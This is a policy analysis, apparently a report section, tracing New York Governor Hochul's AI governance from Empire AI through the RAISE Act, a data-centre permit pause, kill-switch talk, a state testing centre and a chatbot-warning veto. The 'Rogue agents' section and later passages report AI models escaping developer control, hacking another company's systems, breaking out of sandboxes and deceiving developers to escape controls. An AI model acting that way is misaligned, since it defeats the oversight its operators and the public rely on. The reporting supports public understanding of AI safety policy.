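Hochul was already pairing safety with innovation in January 2024. In that year's State of the State address, she proposed Empire AI, a $400 million computing consortium for researchers. She said it would make New York a "national leader in AI research and innovation", according to Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024), and she issued a policy on responsible AI governance alongside it.

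Her case for Empire AI included safety. She argued that computing power had become so expensive that large technology companies had too much control over AI. Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* reports that she warned that researchers, public interest groups and small companies were being left behind, with "enormous implications for AI safety". The sentence reads as if her press office wrote it, but it is an early sign of the bolder claim. When the first phase began in October 2024, her tone was purely promotional. "New York is writing the next chapter of human history," she said, as quoted in *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024).

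Others have described the balance more neatly than Hochul has. After the signing, Tech:NYC called New York a model for "responsible and balanced AI policy", and in January 2026 Tech:NYC (2026) credited her with "balancing innovation with common-sense policy and protections". State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored a bill to pause data centre construction, said good government meant "balancing interests". Hochul focuses more on public trust. In July 2026 she said people did not fear technology itself, only "being left behind by it", according to Good Morning America's *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers* (2026).

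Tech:NYC's praise is weak evidence that safety and innovation are compatible, because the rules it praised placed little burden on its members. The pause on data centres was a harder test of that claim.

### From the January speech to the July pause

Hochul gave her 2026 State of the State address on 13 January, less than four weeks after signing the RAISE Act. She did not mention the act or frontier models in the roughly 50-minute speech, according to Rev's transcript, *NY State of the State Address* (2026). She discussed AI only in calling for three other measures: disabling children's access to chatbots "that can cause serious mental health problems", requiring labels on AI-generated images and videos during elections, and making data centres pay for their power. She called data centres "vital for an innovative future" but said "they guzzle up tremendous amounts of energy".

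Her written agenda did include DIGIT, the office that will oversee frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *New York Note Special Edition* (2026) lists it among the labour and consumer proposals, as "a central body for digital safety and technological governance". So she proposed the office in January, but did not use her most prominent speech of the year to explain why the state needed it.

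In June the legislature passed a moratorium on data centres that would use 20 megawatts or more. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*, observers doubted that Hochul would sign it because she had said the issue should be left to municipalities. On 14 July she imposed a narrower pause by executive order, which stops the state's environmental regulator from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. Four such "hyperscale" centres were operating in New York, and developers had applied to build 39 more.

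Hochul said the pause would last up to a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. The order exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as medical care, education and manufacturing.

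Her reasons for the moratorium were utility bills, water supplies and noise, not the safety of AI models. "The bottom line is progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). She planned to explore having data centre operators pay into a fund to support the grid, and to propose ending their tax subsidies.

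This time the industry objected. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC said "Twelve months is far too long" and that companies would take their investments elsewhere. A plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause would kill well-paid jobs. WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026) reports that President Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue to other states. Asked whether slowing AI companies would help China, Hochul replied, "We're doing it in a smart way." That hardly answers the question, since even a well-designed pause delays construction.

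Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, who preferred the legislature's bill, complained that Hochul's order was a halfway point between the tech industry and her constituents.

The pause shows that the two goals can conflict, at least for a time, and that Hochul will accept some lost investment when they do. But the effect on AI development as a whole is probably small. Inside Climate News reported that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. Hochul also presented the pause as a step towards better-regulated growth, saying that New York wanted "to be the first to get it right".

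### Rogue agents and the September statements

Hochul's language about frontier AI hardened in September, after a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI lost control of a model that then hacked into another company's computers. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own systems and reported that their models had escaped control in similar ways, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Sanders (2026) to the three companies' leaders. Some of the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of sandboxes, test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

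People in the AI industry were also asking for restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In early September, executives of several major companies called for an industry-wide slowdown.

The sponsors of state safety laws responded before Hochul did. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), dated 3 September, they called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and worried about researchers who "cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue". Six days later, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to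 Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026).

Hochul issued a statement the same day, which WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026) published in full. She said the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm about potentially catastrophic risks" and that government had a responsibility "to listen and act". She praised New York's law but conceded that "states cannot solve this problem alone", and she ended by saying that "Washington must act now."

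Hochul usually says that safety and innovation go together, but she once ranked safety higher, saying that federal standards must "put public safety ahead of the race to develop ever more powerful technology". She would have no need to rank them if she believed they always go together. She was asking for this priority in federal standards, though, and did not propose any new limit on developers in New York.

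On 21 September she held a news conference in Manhattan with the RAISE Act's two sponsors and the state attorney general, Letitia James. She repeated a line from her earlier statement, that technological progress must "not come at our own peril". She also introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee, its new deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. Clark (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that Hochul spoke of a new "sheriff of AI street", apparently meaning Gilman.

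Spangler reported that DIGIT would start registering large developers in November and that enforcement would begin in January. The office will also publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. It had hired its first full-time employee with little more than three months to go, a slow start for an office meant to keep up with technology that Hochul described as "changing at warp speed".

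### What a kill switch would add

At the same news conference, Hochul said the state could look into AI "kill switches". Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, described a kill switch as a way for AI companies or the government to turn off a model in an emergency. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had included the idea in recent proposals. The bill in Congress from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system.

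The effect of a kill switch would depend on who controls it. If the law only required a company to be able to shut down its own model, the company would still decide when to do so. If the state could order a shutdown, New York would have a power over models already in use that even the original RAISE Act did not clearly give it, since that bill's release ban was meant to stop a dangerous model before it reached the public. A kill switch would do little about stolen copies or models that anyone can download, because the developer does not control the computers they run on.

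Hochul suggested investigating a kill switch but did not propose one. Legislators were moving faster. Clark reported the same day that a new bill, the TERMINATOR Act, would build on the state's AI safeguards "in several significant ways". The following week Hochul held a meeting on AI's impact on the state, according to CBS News' *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations* (2026).

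### A public laboratory for testing frontier models

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is the best evidence for the bolder form of Hochul's claim. She first announced it in January 2026, with a $30 million donation from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). She launched it on 10 November. It is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), but its more than 80 scientists will stay at their own institutions around the state. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are its interim directors.

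The centre will independently test the safety and security of the most advanced models and develop better ways to measure them, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Its scientists will also study how models work internally, how to make them behave as intended, and how to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Other subjects include biosecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. Morrisett gave the example of stopping agents from escaping their sandboxes, as some had in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026).

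Empire AI, now a $500 million project, will supply the computing power, and SUNY is making an initial research investment of $25 million. Hochul had promoted Empire AI as a way to make discoveries, and its machines will also help to check the industry's products. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said at the launch. This is a sharper criticism of the industry than anything she is known to have said while negotiating the RAISE Act, which relies heavily on companies' own tests.

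She also boasted that the scientists would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". That is hard to believe, since the US Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the largest supercomputers in the world. Her office's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) had made the safer claim of "some of the strongest computing power in the U.S."

The centre could make the RAISE Act more useful. Hell Gate reported that the centre's researchers will assess the safety frameworks that companies submit, so people with the right expertise will read them. But the act does not require developers to give the centre their models before release. Unless companies agree to share them early, the researchers will be testing products that the public already uses. If they find a serious danger, they can publish their findings or take them to DIGIT, but the state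 cannot stop a release under the act.

### The November veto

Ten days after launching the centre, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Gonzalez had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously.

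*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quoted Hochul's written explanation. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have applied even to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought it might violate federal free speech protections.

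Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill and warned that it might be unconstitutional. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her. Her objection about artistic content is reasonable, but it does not fully explain a veto. She could have asked for a chapter amendment exempting such content, just as she had asked for much larger changes to the RAISE Act. The notice would also have been a light burden, since ChatGPT and some other services already display one. Vanel said he hoped to reach a compromise with her in 2027.

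Four days after the veto, on 24 November, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots. At the signing she promised a package of AI proposals for her next State of the State address, in January 2027, according to *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda* (Clark, 2026). She still had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the legislature's stricter data centre bill.

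### The dangers she names

Hochul is most specific about harms that voters can already see, especially those to children. In October she signed restrictions on chatbots, calling herself "New York's mom Governor" and speaking of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). A month later she said AI toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). She is also specific about election deepfakes, electricity bills and water.

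She is much vaguer about frontier models. She has referred to "potentially catastrophic risks", but attributed the warning to the people building AI, and in her September statement she did not say what the catastrophe might be. She did not mention bioweapons or large cyberattacks, the examples the RAISE Act's sponsors had used from the start.

Hochul did not mention loss of human control over AI or human extinction in that statement, in her January speech or in the remarks reporters quoted from her news conferences. Her kill switch suggestion comes closest to the first, because one reason to want an emergency shutdown is that a system may act against its operators' wishes. The law she signed addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. Unlike Hochul, Morrisett and the sponsors spoke openly about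 agents escaping or going rogue.

### Did she reverse herself?

Edwards, writing for the New York news site Hell Gate, called the September announcement "a significant about-face" for a governor who had watered down the RAISE Act a year earlier. This seems at least partly right. Hochul ignored frontier AI in her January speech, but by September she was calling for urgent federal action. She clearly changed her position on data centres, from leaving the matter to municipalities to imposing a statewide pause.

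Yet most of what Hochul announced on 21 September was the weakened law taking effect. Gilman was joining an office Hochul had agreed to create in December 2025, and the registration and reporting duties came from the same compromise. The kill switch was new, but she had committed only to considering it. Nothing she is known to have said since suggests that she wants to restore the release ban or the original fines.

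The alternative reading is that Hochul has consistently favoured targeted rules and state investment. It fits Empire AI, the exemptions in her data centre order, the veto and the new centre. It also explains why she could accept disclosure duties for a few large developers but not a warning label for every AI service. But it does not explain why she removed the release ban, a narrow rule that applied only to models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

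The second reading is closer to the truth about frontier models, where her tone has changed much more than her policy. The summer's incidents gave her a good reason to sound more worried. She also had a political reason, since polls showed that voters were deeply sceptical of data centres, and Campbell reported that she made the pause a key part of her re-election campaign. But after the November election she launched the centre, signed the toy ban and promised more regulation, so the harder tone was not just for the campaign. She also issued the veto after the election.
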